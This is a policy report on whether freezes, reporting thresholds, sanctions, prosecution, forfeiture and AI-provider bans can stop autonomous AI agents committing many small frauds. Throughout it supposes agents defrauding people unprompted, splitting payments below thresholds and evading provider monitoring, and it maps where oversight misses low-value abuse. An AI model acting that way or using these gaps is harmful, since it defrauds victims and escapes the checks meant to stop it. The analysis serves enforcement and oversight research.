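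Circle freezes addresses far less often than Tether. AMLBot counts 372 addresses and $109 million frozen by Circle over the same three years, against $3.29 billion for Tether. Bitquery's count for Circle is higher, at 808 addresses on Ethereum alone, but Tether has frozen 3,068 there. On AMLBot's figures, Circle froze about $293,000 per address and Tether about $453,000. If Circle froze less often because it acted only on the biggest thefts, its average should be higher than Tether's, so its threshold seems to depend more on paperwork than on the amount of money.

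### How quickly the money leaves

Bitquery also compared how much money had left each address by the time Tether froze it. On Ethereum, 41% of the USDT an address had received was gone if the freeze came within a week of its first receipt, and 88% if it came after more than six months. On Tron, the shares were 72% and 99%.

Bitquery goes too far in concluding that Tether's success depends almost entirely on its speed. The money that left includes ordinary spending, and an address that has been in use for longer has had more time to spend. The comparison also measures speed from the first payment received, when there may have been nothing to suspect. Even so, only about one in five freezes in 2026 came within the first week, and the proportion on Ethereum is lower now than in 2023, although Tether freezes many more addresses.

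Some freezes are mistakes. Tether had released 1,303 of the frozen addresses by August 2026, after a median of 386 days on Ethereum and 49 on Tron. Labelling services had linked only four of these to crime, so Bitquery regards the whole group as people frozen in error. The lack of labels is limited evidence of error, because the same services had flagged only about 5% of the addresses that are still frozen. But some of the releases must be corrections, and Bitquery suggests that holders of small balances are the least likely to get one, since nobody will put much effort into a dispute over $600.

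### Disputes over Circle's refusals

Most public complaints about slow freezes in 2025 and 2026 concern Circle. *Crypto giant Circle rebuffed efforts to help scam victims, police say*, by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, describes a man in Walworth County, Wisconsin, who met "Lenora" through an unsolicited text message in about May 2025. She persuaded him to put his savings into a fake investment platform. In August a county court ordered Circle to freeze about 381,000 USDC of the stolen money, and Circle did so immediately. In December a judge ordered Circle to cancel those tokens and issue new ones to the sheriff's office. Circle replied that it had no technical means to do this.

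State prosecutors then charged the company with a misdemeanour (in April 2026, according to Protos' *Circle's refusal to 'burn and reissue' stolen USDC angers prosecutors, report*). Circle called the charge meritless and said the Wisconsin court had no jurisdiction. A tracing expert told ICIJ that Circle could simply update its contract to allow what the judge had ordered. Circle had also told the court in a footnote that it had agreed to a similar arrangement with federal prosecutors, in which it would permanently freeze the old tokens and issue new ones to victims.

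The delay in that case came after the freeze, but other officers report trouble getting a freeze at all. Scott Simons, a detective in Milwaukee County, told ICIJ of more than a dozen cases in which Circle declined a police request or a court order arrived too late. New York prosecutors made the same complaint to US senators in January 2026. They also suggested that Circle has a financial motive, because it earns interest on the reserves behind frozen tokens until it pays them out. That could explain a reluctance to return frozen money but not a reluctance to freeze it, since a company that profited from frozen tokens would want more of them.

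Circle's defenders say it should wait for a court before freezing USDC. After thieves took about $280 million from Drift, a trading service on the Solana blockchain, in 2026, a law firm sued Circle for letting them move stolen USDC through Circle's own transfer service. CryptoPotato's *Analyst Defends Circle's No-Freeze Stance on $280M Drift Hack Funds* reports how Lorenzo Valente, research director at the investment firm ARK Invest, responded. He argued that institutions use USDC because Circle cannot block them arbitrarily, and that within minutes of a hack some of the tokens belong to traders who had nothing to do with it. He also doubted that Drift's loss was a straightforward theft, because the attackers had exploited a market and its price data.

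Valente is right that freezing on suspicion harms bystanders, but Circle's requirement for a court order does not reliably prevent this. Days before the Drift hack, Circle froze 16 wallets belonging to businesses because of a sealed civil lawsuit in New York. AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets* (2026) found that one of the wallets was part of a bridge between blockchains, which a manual check could have revealed. By Bitquery's count, Circle reverses 27.6% of its freezes on Ethereum and Tether reverses 11.3%, which could mean that Circle makes more mistakes or that it corrects more of them.

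The Drift case also shows that even a large loss may not lead to a freeze. The $280 million theft was far above any plausible minimum and was widely watched, but Circle did not freeze the money because nobody had brought it a legal order in time.

Yet Circle can freeze tokens quickly. In October 2026 thieves stole billions of dollars in tokens from the exchange Binance. Chowdhary's *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (2026) reports that Circle froze $823 million in USDC and Tether more than 1.5 billion USDT. Daodu's *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (2026) says that the freezes came within hours and that some of the wallets did not belong to the thieves. CoinLab's *Abu Dhabi court* (2026) reports that Circle and 17 other firms were later ordered to keep the stolen tokens frozen. On 25 November, Thompson's *DOJ Seeks Forfeiture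 of $1.1B in USDC Tied to Binance Hack* (2026) reported that the US government was seeking permanent ownership of more than $1.1 billion in USDC.

### What the GENIUS Act requires

The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed on 18 July 2025, is the first US federal law on stablecoins. It takes effect no later than 18 January 2027. Issuers will then have to comply with lawful orders and have the technical ability to do so. The Act defines a lawful order as one that a court or an authorised federal agency issues under federal law, requiring the issuer to seize, freeze, burn or block the transfer of its tokens. The order must identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable particularity, and the people it affects must be able to appeal.

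The mention of burning makes it hard for an issuer to keep saying it cannot cancel tokens. But the definition covers only orders under federal law, so a state warrant like the one in Wisconsin may not qualify, and a police officer's email has no legal force under it. An issuer that waits for an order, as Circle does, will be complying with this part of the Act. Tether's practice of freezing tokens sooner will be voluntary.

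The Act has no minimum amount either. A court could order a freeze of $50, but somebody would have to apply for it, and the victim or the police would bear the cost. BlockSec adds that the Act makes issuers financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, and that foreign issuers such as Tether must register and show that they can obey US orders. Issuers will therefore have to look for suspicious activity themselves as well as respond when others find it.

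### What exchanges have to report

Exchanges already have that duty, and they know their customers' names, which issuers usually don't. They have to identify their customers, keep records of payments and report some payments to the authorities. The main rules use different amounts, given here as of 2025.

| Rule | Amount | What the firm must do |
|---|---|---|
| US currency transaction report | Over $10,000 in cash in one day | Report the transaction to the Treasury |
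| US suspicious-activity report | $2,000 for exchanges and other money services businesses; $5,000 for banks | Report activity that it knows or suspects to be unlawful or designed to evade the rules |
| US travel rule | $3,000 | Send the payer's and recipient's details along with the payment |
| International standard of the Financial Action Task Force | 1,000 dollars or euros | Send the same kind of details, which countries may let firms leave unverified below this amount |
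| EU rule for crypto transfers | No minimum | Send details with every transfer; above €1,000, also check whether a self-custodied wallet belongs to the customer |

The best-known rule, the $10,000 currency report, applies only to notes and coins, so an exchange that moves $50,000 in USDC for a customer doesn't file one. It may still have to file a suspicious-activity report, and it must send the travel-rule details to the next firm.

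The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, writes standards that countries put into their own laws. The US can therefore keep a travel-rule threshold three times as high as the one the task force recommends. The EU removed the minimum for crypto in December 2024, so even a ten-cent payment between two European exchanges now carries the names of both customers. The EU rule doesn't apply if neither side uses an exchange or a similar firm, because there is no firm to collect the names.

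A reporting threshold limits what the authorities can see, but crossing it need not lead to any action. A US exchange normally has 30 days to file a report after it detects suspicious activity, may leave the account open, and must not tell the customer about the report. The report goes into a database that investigators search, and it may matter only years later, when someone looks up the same name or address in another case.

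### Why splitting a payment doesn't avoid the rules

Any fixed threshold gives people a reason to keep payments just below it, so lawmakers required firms to add related payments together and made it a crime to split payments to avoid the threshold.

A US bank must treat several cash deposits in one day as one if it knows they are by or for the same person, so it has to report three deposits of $4,000 as $12,000. The rule on suspicious activity is broader, because it covers transactions that "aggregate" to the $2,000 minimum and has no one-day limit. If an exchange sees a suspicious pattern of 100 payments of $30, the $3,000 total is over the minimum. These duties depend on what the firm knows. An exchange can add up payments through its own accounts, but it may not know about the same customer's payments elsewhere.

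Before 1986, US courts disagreed about whether customers broke the law by splitting their deposits, since the duty to report fell on the bank. Congress then made it an offence to split transactions to evade a report. The offence applies even when the money is legal, because it consists of depriving the authorities of information.

That purpose separates splitting from ordinary small payments. A program that buys thousands of weather forecasts for a tenth of a cent each makes small payments because that is the price of a forecast. An agent that divided up a large transfer without anyone telling it to would be a harder case. Prosecutors would need to show a person's purpose, and the operator might truthfully say that they had none. The exchange would still have the same duty to report a suspicious pattern.

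### Users and exchangers

The rules bind firms that handle other people's money and do not cover most people who use crypto. According to Allen and colleagues, 2013 guidance from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that receives the reports, classified exchangers and administrators of virtual currency as money transmitters, but not users, a group that includes ordinary holders and miners who spend what they mine.

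That summary is accurate, but it doesn't explain how FinCEN distinguishes users from exchangers and administrators. FinCEN's 2013 guidance defined a user as someone who obtains virtual currency to buy goods or services. An exchanger is in business to exchange it for ordinary money, other funds or other virtual currency, and an administrator is in business to issue it and can withdraw it from circulation. The category depends on what a person does with the currency, so the same person can be a user in one transaction and an exchanger in another. The guidance treated someone who created coins and sold them for ordinary money as a money transmitter. FinCEN softened this in 2014, when it ruled that a miner could sell coins on its own account and still be a user.

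When an agent buys computing with its operator's USDC, the operator therefore seems to be a user, and neither of them has to register, identify the seller or file reports. FinCEN's 2019 guidance confirmed this for people who pay from self-custodied wallets on their own behalf.

The position changes if the agent moves money for others. In its 2019 guidance, FinCEN concluded that the definition of a money transmitter could apply to a program that runs on a blockchain and accepts and transmits value, to the program's owners or operators, or to both. It compared such programs to cash machines that sell crypto, whose owners cannot avoid the rules by letting a machine serve the customer. An agent that exchanged tokens for strangers as a business would put its operator in the same position, even if each exchange was worth a few cents, because the duty to register has no general minimum for money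 transmitters. But nobody can enforce that duty until someone finds the unregistered business, and such a business files no reports that would help them find it.

### Agents' payments through x402

Many payments between machines use x402, a standard for selling access to data or software over the web. When an agent asks for something that costs money, the seller's server replies with a price. The agent signs an authorisation to pay, usually in USDC. A company called a facilitator then checks the authorisation, submits it to the blockchain and pays the transaction fee.

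Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, measured these payments on Base, a blockchain that the exchange Coinbase launched, and on Solana. They matched USDC transfers from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 against lists of known facilitators.

| | Base | Solana |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 136.7 million | 49.5 million |
| Total value | $44.1 million | $9.0 million |
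| Average payment | $0.32 | $0.18 |
| Paying addresses | 491,587 | 227,133 |

The Solana figures are an upper limit, because payments there leave a less distinctive record. On both chains, the average payment is thousands of times smaller than any of the US reporting amounts. An agent would need to make about 6,200 average payments on Base to reach $2,000. All x402 payments on Base over nine months came to less than the $50.25 million that Tether froze at a single address in January 2025.

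Most of the payments weren't purchases from independent sellers. Ling and colleagues traced where the paying addresses got their money and where the receiving addresses sent it. On Base, 21% of the payments went from an address to itself or around a closed loop, and another 64% stayed within a group of linked addresses. Such a group might belong to someone inflating the figures, or to a company moving its customers' money around internally. Only 15% reached an address outside any group they could identify, and those payments averaged $0.63. The value of independent trade is between $188,000, the amount that reached a named service outside the payer's group, and $20.3 million.

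Few sellers have earned enough to attract attention. Of the 624 receiving addresses in the main x402 catalogue that had ever received a payment, half had earned less than $4 in total, and 97 had earned $100 or more. These addresses belong to sellers of every kind, many of which may not involve an AI agent.

Small payments can add up to a large balance, which an issuer would see at the address that collects them even if each payer saw only about a cent. One group of addresses in the study made 31.6 million payments to its own central address, averaging 1.3 cents and totaling $415,765, nearly eight times the median USDT freeze on Ethereum. Nothing suggests that the group committed a crime, and almost all the money went back to the address that had supplied it.

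Circle is the issuer that matters here, because nearly all x402 payments are in USDC. Like a chain's validators, it could block an agent's address without knowing who or what controls it, but it would have trouble finding agents in general. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other USDC transfer that someone else can submit for the payer. So someone outside Circle has to complain about an agent, and Circle's policy normally requires a legal order with the complaint.

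Suppose an order costs $5,000 in lawyers' and investigators' time and has an even chance of arriving while the money is still there. The threshold is then $5,000 / 0.5, or $10,000, which is about 31,000 average payments on Base. If the agent spends its income on computing as soon as it receives it, its balance may never get that high, and a freeze would recover little for the victims. The freeze would still stop the agent from spending anything it later receives at that address, but a court that values only the money it can return will not count that benefit.

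Facilitators could act less formally, because they don't need a court order to refuse to submit a payment. A facilitator also sees all the small payments it submits for an address, so it can add them up. One facilitator handled 64% of x402 payments on Base, and one, possibly the same company, handled 68% on Solana. But Base has 30 facilitators, and a refusal by one of them would interrupt an agent's payments without freezing its money.

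## Sanctions and prosecution

Stablecoin issuers block every address on the US sanctions list, however little it holds, so the Treasury in effect decides on these blocks when it chooses whom to list. Prosecutors similarly choose whom to charge, one case at a time. A listing or a conviction can hurt an operator far more than a frozen balance, but it takes officials more work, and they have to name a target.

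### How an address gets onto the sanctions list

OFAC first needs a legal ground for sanctions. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who has declared a national emergency can block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Executive orders then set out who can be sanctioned. Executive Order 13694, which OFAC used in 2022 against the mixing service Tornado Cash, covers hacking and similar activity that comes largely from outside the United States and poses a "significant threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy. The order sets no dollar threshold for a significant threat, but petty theft is unlikely to qualify.

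OFAC's staff then assemble the evidence, which can include classified intelligence and blockchain tracing. They need only reason to believe that the target meets the criteria, and no judge has to approve the decision. The target gets no warning, because it could use the time to move its money. OFAC publishes the target's name and any crypto addresses it has found, which it has done since 2018. A target can petition for removal or sue, but courts usually defer to the Treasury on national security.

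Once the listing appears, US firms must block any of the target's property that they hold, report it within ten business days and stop dealing with the target. A firm can owe a civil penalty even if it didn't know whom it was dealing with, and even if the sums were small. In 2020 BitGo, a wallet company, paid $98,830 because of 183 transactions with users in sanctioned places. The transactions totaled $9,127.79, or about $50 each. BitGo was an identifiable American company whose records showed where its users were, so OFAC had little to investigate.

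### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts on Ethereum. A user deposits a fixed amount of ether into a shared pool and later withdraws the same amount to a new address by proving that one of the deposits was theirs, without revealing which. OFAC sanctioned the service and its contract addresses on 8 August 2022. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*, the authorities claimed that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019, much of it for North Korea's Lazarus Group. Elliptic, a tracing company, estimated that about $7 billion in total had passed through the service, of which about $1.5 billion was criminal proceeds.

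Circle and GitHub reacted quickly. Circle froze about 75,000 USDC in the contracts, and GitHub took down the developers' code and suspended their accounts. The contracts kept running. Many Ethereum validators began using blocks from suppliers that left out Tornado Cash transactions, and by November 2022 such blocks made up almost four-fifths of new blocks. Users could still get their transactions through by waiting for one of the other blocks.

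Someone sent small amounts of ether through Tornado Cash to celebrities' public addresses. The recipients could not refuse the money, and any Americans among them now technically had blocked property to report. OFAC replied in September 2022 that its rules applied, but that it would not prioritise enforcement against people who reported such gifts late. Agencies rarely announce that they will leave a breach alone. OFAC gave up little by doing so, since the recipients had done nothing wrong.

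Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury with funding from Coinbase. They lost in a Texas district court in 2023, but the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled in their favour on 26 November 2024. The judges reasoned that the 1977 law applies only to property, which must be something a person can own and keep others from using. The developers permanently gave up their power to change the main pool contracts in 2020. Since then nobody has been able to alter them, remove them or exclude anyone from using them, so nobody owns them. The court also rejected the Treasury's fallback arguments that the contracts were agreements or services. It did not extend its ruling to contracts that somebody could still change, and it left any gap in the law for Congress to fill.

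The Treasury lifted the sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025 (Asianet Newsable, *The Tornado Cash Trial Is Not Over Yet*) but kept Roman Semenov, one of the three founders, on its sanctions list.

The appeals ruling concerns code that nobody controls, so it may not protect an agent's balance. Whoever or whatever holds the private key can keep everyone else from spending the money, which makes the balance look like property. The Treasury would still have to show that a foreign person had an interest in it, which could be difficult if the key sits in a sealed processor and the person who launched the agent has no claim on the funds. No court has decided that question.

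### The case against Roman Storm

US authorities continued to prosecute the founders after the sanctions were lifted. They had arrested Roman Storm in August 2023. According to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*, prosecutors charged him with conspiring to launder money, to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business and to violate sanctions. In August 2025 a Manhattan jury convicted him on the licensing charge, which carries up to five years in prison, but could not agree on the other two.

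Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to acquit him on every count. Crypto Valley Journal reports that at a hearing on 9 April 2026, she asked a prosecutor whether merely creating Tornado Cash was a crime. He said no, but when she asked about maintaining it, he suggested that could be a crime. Prosecutors had argued in writing that Storm deployed, maintained and updated the service and collected millions in fees while knowing that sanctioned hackers used it. His lawyers replied that knowing about misuse doesn't prove criminal intent.

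Failla did not rule that day. Prosecutors had asked to retry the two undecided charges between 5 and 12 October 2026. Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* quotes Amanda Tuminelli of the DeFi Education Fund, who attended the hearing and thought the judge's interest in retrial dates at the end of 2026 meant the case would continue. Storm left court on $2 million bail, still challenging his one conviction.

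Patrick Wilson, general counsel of the Solana Policy Institute, objected that under the government's theory, lawful work becomes a crime once criminals use a tool at "sufficient (though unspecified) scale". He has a point, since a developer can't tell in advance how much misuse is too much. But scale is also evidence of what the developer knew. A person who keeps collecting fees after public reports of a theft worth hundreds of millions of dollars will find it harder to claim ignorance than someone whose software handled one stolen $300 payment.

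The Justice Department has since narrowed its approach. Matthew Galeotti, a senior official, said after the verdict that writing code without bad intent is not a crime, and that the department would not approve new charges where software is truly decentralised and only automates payments between users. Crypto Valley Journal says this directly contradicts the Storm case, but the contradiction is only partial, because Galeotti was talking about new charges and prosecutors deny that Storm merely wrote code. Dutch judges were harsher with another developer, Alexey Pertsev, sentencing him in May 2024 to 64 months in prison for laundering $2.2 billion.

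### How police and prosecutors choose cases

All these cases involve sums in the billions, but most frauds are far smaller. Under the US Department of Justice's archived policy *Mail Fraud And Wire Fraud*, federal prosecutors should not ordinarily charge a scheme that consists of "isolated transactions between individuals, involving minor loss to the victims", which should be left to state courts. They should seriously consider charging schemes aimed at a class of people or the general public if there is a substantial pattern of conduct.

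Besides a crime's size, the Department of Justice's *Department Releases Intake and Charging Policy for Computer Crime Matters* (2016) tells prosecutors to weigh its effect on a district or community and whether another jurisdiction would prosecute it effectively. When the victims live in many places, that last factor can leave a crime unprosecuted, because each office may expect another to take the case.

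Local offices have also set their own figures. The Department of Justice's *Charging Theft From Interstate Shipment*, also archived, encourages US Attorneys to draw up guidelines with dollar thresholds. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the FBI in Los Angeles would not pursue a bank fraud unless the thief had taken at least $100,000, which is nearly $250,000 in 2026 money. It would investigate a bank robbery over a small sum, evidently because violence mattered more than the amount.

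The table gives the clearest published minimums, including three that later parts of this section explain.

| Where the minimum applies | Amount | Does it allow losses or sums to be added together? |
|---|---|---|
| Bank fraud investigations by the FBI in Los Angeles (1990) | $100,000 | Not stated |
| FBI process for recalling international wires (2019) | $50,000 | No, it applied to each wire |
| Theft from interstate shipments, examples that US Attorneys could adopt | $100 or $250 | Not stated |
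| Some federal computer-crime charges | $5,000 | Yes, across victims within one year |
| Federal forfeiture of cash | Generally $5,000, or $1,000 if there is a related prosecution | Depends on what agents seize together |

The Los Angeles figure is old, but small frauds still seem to get little attention. Handberg (2025), a former federal prosecutor, reviewed cases from 2017 to 2024 and found that prosecutors were pursuing fewer lower-loss frauds. But the Department of Justice's *Assistant Attorney General Colin M. McDonald Issues Memorandum*, from August 2026, commits a new fraud division to prosecuting fraud "no matter its size or complexity". The memorandum focuses on fraud against taxpayers, however, so a private person who loses $300 may see little benefit. McDonald (2026) also promises the division data scientists and automated litigation support. If these reduce the work needed to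 build a case, they could lower the threshold more than the commitment to prosecute fraud of any size does.

### Stopping a transfer before the money is gone

The FBI can sometimes halt a payment without prosecuting anyone. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center takes reports from the public, and a recovery team there asks banks to freeze money that victims have just sent. The team calls this the Financial Fraud Kill Chain.

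In 2019 the process for international wires had four published criteria. ALTA's *Hit by Wire Transfer Fraud?* (2019), a guide from the trade association for title insurers, gives them as follows:

1. The wire was for $50,000 or more.
2. It went abroad.
3. The bank had sent a formal recall notice through SWIFT, the network that banks use for payment messages.
4. The victim had sent the money within the past 72 hours.

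The FBI has since become less specific. Its *International Kill Chain Process* says staff check that a complaint "meets established thresholds", and its *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* refers to criteria, but neither gives an amount. It is unclear whether the $50,000 minimum still applies.

In 2025, the team took on 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion and froze $679 million, or 58%, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The average incident involved about $298,000, compared with $20,699 for the average complaint. Domestic incidents averaged about $233,000 and international ones just over $1 million, though some must have been much smaller. The FBI urges victims to report losses of any size, but the team took on the equivalent of only about one complaint in 260.

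FinCEN handles the foreign side of the process by asking its counterparts abroad to stop the money. Since 2015 it has helped 5,790 victims and intercepted $1.8 billion, or about $311,000 per victim (FinCEN, 2026). A request must include the amount, among other information, but FinCEN lists no minimum. It advises victims that recovery is most likely within 72 hours, and someone who loses a few dollars to an agent may not notice in that time.

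### Complaints and prosecutions

The FBI's centre received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion. Federal courts sentence a little over 5,000 people a year for fraud, theft and embezzlement, according to the US Sentencing Commission. That is about one person sentenced for every 200 complaints, but the comparison is rough because state courts convict many more people, one defendant may be behind hundreds of complaints, and some of those 5,000 committed frauds that nobody reported to the FBI.

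The average loss also misrepresents what a typical victim loses. Investment frauds averaged about $118,500 per complaint in 2025, while phishing and spoofing averaged about $1,100. The FBI doesn't publish a median, but the Federal Trade Commission, which collects its own reports from consumers, put the median at $497 in 2024 among people who reported losing money to fraud. That is about one-hundredth of the 2019 minimum for recalling a wire. The true total is unknown, and GAO, the US government's audit office, notes that there is no single federal estimate of how many scams take place or what they cost.

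The UK's National Audit Office reported in 2022 that about 4,800 frauds led to a charge or summons in England and Wales in the year to March 2022. Police and the reporting bodies recorded about 936,000 frauds over the same period, so the charge rate was about 0.5%. Some cases take longer than a year to reach a charge, but even if the rate were many times higher, most victims could not expect one.

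### When enforcement is worth its cost

Economists have a standard way of thinking about such low rates. In *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), Gary Becker treated an offender as someone who compares the gain from a crime with its expected punishment. If q is the chance of punishment, f is the fine and g is the gain, a person who cares only about the average outcome is deterred when

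q × f > g

A low chance of punishment can deter as well as a high one if the fine is large enough. If the chance is 0.5%, deterring a fraud that gains £300 requires a fine of more than £60,000. Becker pointed out that raising fines costs the state little, whereas raising the chance of punishment requires more police and courts.

The 0.5% rate is per reported fraud, not per offender. If each of 1,000 frauds carried an independent 0.5% risk of a charge, the chance of at least one charge would exceed 99%. But the risks are not independent when one unknown person commits all 1,000, because police who can't identify that person for one fraud probably can't for the others. The official rate could therefore overstate or understate the risk to someone who runs an agent.

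A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell added enforcement costs to the model in 1992. They separated fixed costs, which stay the same however many people offend, from variable costs, which arise with each offender whom the state pursues. In a simple version, the best fine is

f = h/q + k

where h is the harm and k is the cost of imposing the fine. If an agent causes $300 of harm, the chance of punishment is one in ten and a prosecution costs $20,000, the fine should be $23,000. Most of that pays for the prosecution. Fixed costs do not enter the fine, but they affect whether detection is worth paying for at all. A tracing unit that costs $2 million a year costs $20,000 per case if it handles 100 cases, and $200 if it handles 10,000.

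The model describes what a government should do to make society better off, but prosecutors face different incentives. Fines don't go into the prosecutor's budget, so even a case whose fine would cover its cost takes up a lawyer who could be working on something larger. The threat of a $23,000 fine also does not deter an operator who can't pay it or never hears of it. The agent itself has no reason to avoid a fine beyond what it holds, unless losing money would interfere with its goal.

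### Many small frauds and the de minimis trap

David Wall, a British criminologist, raised a similar concern about the internet in the 2000s. He argued that networked computers let one person commit a vast number of tiny crimes at once, such as stealing £1 from each of 50 million people instead of robbing a bank of £50 million. Each loss is too small for the victim's local police to investigate, so the whole series can escape attention. Wall called this the de minimis trap, after the legal maxim *de minimis non curat lex*, meaning that the law does not concern itself with trifles.

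Prosecutors can often charge many small losses together, so the trap does not come from criminal law itself. US wire fraud, the usual charge for an online scam, has no minimum loss, and the offence is the scheme as a whole. Some US computer-crime charges require a loss of at least $5,000, but prosecutors can add up the losses of everyone affected within a year. In England and Wales, a single charge can cover many incidents if together they form a course of conduct.

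Judges also add up the losses. In the earlier example, an agent causes 1,000 losses of $300 each. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Larceny, Embezzlement, and Other Forms of Theft* (2009), wire fraud starts at offence level 7, and a loss of $5,000 or less adds nothing. A first offender with one $300 victim would face a recommended sentence of zero to six months. With all 1,000 victims, the $300,000 total adds 12 levels and the number of victims adds 6, which raises the recommendation to 57 to 71 months. The commission has revised the figures since 2009 and judges can depart from them, but losses are still added together.

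The remaining problem arises earlier, when somebody has to notice that 1,000 complaints concern one scheme. The FBI's complaint centre exists partly for this purpose. It combines related complaints before referring them to investigators, which the FBI says helps to build "prosecutorial levels" for a case.

Two cases from 2025 show that linking complaints can help investigators. Complaints to the centre connected more than 600 victims and $48.7 million in losses to a call-centre network in Noida, India. The total encouraged Indian police to pursue the network, and they arrested six people in December. In San Diego, the centre's reports led the FBI to more than 500 victims of another group, with losses of over $40 million. But the average victim in both cases lost about $80,000, so neither case shows that investigators would put the same effort into linking losses of $3. Victims of such small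 losses are also less likely to complain.

An earlier complaint can also make a later one easier to act on. In March 2025 the recovery team froze a bank account that had received more than $1.3 million from a Missouri victim. The following month a city government in Oregon lost over $6 million to the same account. Because the bank had recorded the account as fraudulent, it alerted the Oregon bank, which recalled the money. An earlier complaint could help in the same way against an agent that reuses an address, even if that complaint was too small for anyone to act on.

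### Whom prosecutors could charge

An AI agent is not a legal person, so prosecutors cannot charge it and need another defendant, even in a well-documented case. Most serious crimes also require proof of what a human defendant knew or intended. Investigators may trace an agent to a person and still be unsure what that person did wrong.

The deployer, who starts the agent and gives it a goal, is the most obvious candidate for prosecution. US law treats anyone who wilfully causes a criminal act as if they had committed it, so it treats telling software to defraud people the same as defrauding them directly. Prosecution is harder when a deployer asks for something lawful, such as trading profits, and the agent commits fraud unprompted. Prosecutors would then look for evidence that the deployer learned of the fraud and let it continue, or deliberately avoided finding out. The act itself must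 also be a crime. Villani (2026) reports in *MIT Brothers Beat 'First Of Its Kind' $25M Crypto Heist Case* that in November 2026 a judge ruled for two brothers accused of a 12-second crypto heist because the government had not shown lies or deception.

Victims can sometimes sue a deployer whom prosecutors would not charge. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$650 in damages after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about a refund. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The passenger did not have to prove intent, and the sum was far below any prosecutor's threshold, but he did know which company to sue.

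A developer who only wrote the agent's software is harder to prosecute. The prosecutor in Storm's case conceded that creating Tornado Cash was not a crime, and the Justice Department has said it will not prosecute people for writing code without bad intent. The risk of prosecution increases when a developer keeps updating the software and takes a share of its income after learning what it does. If the developer published the code once and somebody else runs it, there may be nothing to charge the developer with.

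A hosting firm usually knows even less about the agent. It sells computing to thousands of customers, and prosecutors would have to show that it knowingly helped with a crime. A warning from police or a victim could make that easier to prove, because the firm could no longer claim ignorance. The firm could also easily avoid trouble by closing the account.

The beneficiary is whoever ends up with the money. A person who knowingly accepts the proceeds of a fraud can be guilty of money laundering even if they took no part in it. One US laundering offence applies only to transactions over $10,000, but another has no minimum. Tracing the money to a beneficiary works well when an agent pays its owner. It fails when the agent spends everything on its own computing, because the main recipient is then a host that gave fair value for the payment.

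In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator for derivatives, sued Ooki DAO, a group of token holders who governed a trading service by voting. The founders had hoped that handing control to the group would put the service beyond enforcement. A federal judge let the regulator serve the lawsuit through the website's help chat and an online forum, and in 2023 ordered the group to pay $643,542 after nobody appeared to defend it. The court could treat the voters as an association because they made decisions together, but there is no such group when an agent has a single absent deployer and no voters.

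### Seizing money without a defendant

The absence of a defendant matters less if the aim is to recover the money. In a US civil forfeiture case, the government sues the property itself. It must show that the property is more likely than not connected to a crime, but it doesn't need to convict or even identify anyone. People who claim to own the property can contest the case. An agent could not make a claim, so if no human did, the government would normally win by default. Since 2024, UK courts have also been able to order crypto forfeited without a conviction.

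The Justice Department's policy manual generally sets a $5,000 minimum for forfeiting cash, because storage, notices and legal work could cost more than a smaller seizure brings in. Prosecutors can make exceptions, and local offices can set higher minimums. Under a similar limit for crypto, prosecutors would seldom seek forfeiture if an agent kept $4,000 at an address and spent the rest, although investigators could combine the balances of several addresses if they had linked them to the same scheme.

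The government also needs someone who can carry out the order. Circle and Tether can do this for their own tokens, and an exchange can hand over a customer's balance. If an agent holds ether in a self-custodied wallet, a court can declare that the money belongs to the government, but officials can't collect it without the private key.

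## AI companies, hosting firms and incident-reporting laws

Officials who can't collect an agent's ether may still be able to get the agent switched off. An agent needs a model to decide what to do and a computer to run its software, and it usually rents both. The companies that supply them can close an account in minutes without a court order. But they have to notice the agent first, and each sees only part of what it does.

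### How a model provider cuts off an account

Most agents reach their model over the internet. The agent's software sends text to the AI company's servers and gets the model's answer back, so the company handles every step of the agent's reasoning. Companies generally police this traffic in three stages:

1. Classifiers, which are models trained to recognise forbidden requests, check the text. They can block one answer without closing the account.
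2. If an account sets off repeated alerts, or somebody outside the company complains, staff look through its history and search for linked accounts.
3. The company warns the customer, limits the account or bans it. The customer can usually appeal.

Terms of service generally set no minimum level of harm for a ban, and a ban costs the company little beyond the customer's fees. C is therefore small in the rule p × L > C once staff have recognised the abuse. Recognising it is harder, because a message asking for $300 looks much the same in a fraud as in ordinary business, so the company may have to review a long series of actions together. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in ways earlier tests had missed during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before it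 restored access for some users.

A company can't read a sequence that it hasn't kept, and some business customers require OpenAI to retain none of their data. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* previewed a system that analyses these customers' text without showing it to staff, discards it and keeps only narrow signals of abuse. OpenAI wants the system to find "patterns of serious abuse", which might not include repeated $3 frauds over a year.

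Stricter filters also hinder legitimate users. The Record reports that after agents attacked Hugging Face in July, its security team tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 logged events, but the models' safety filters blocked some of the work.

AI companies' public reports on misuse mostly describe organised operations. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its model, Claude, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand ransoms, some above $500,000. The same report covered smaller criminal operations, including someone who sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 a copy. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. Many of the propaganda campaigns had reached few real people, so the company doesn't wait for an operation to succeed before disrupting it.

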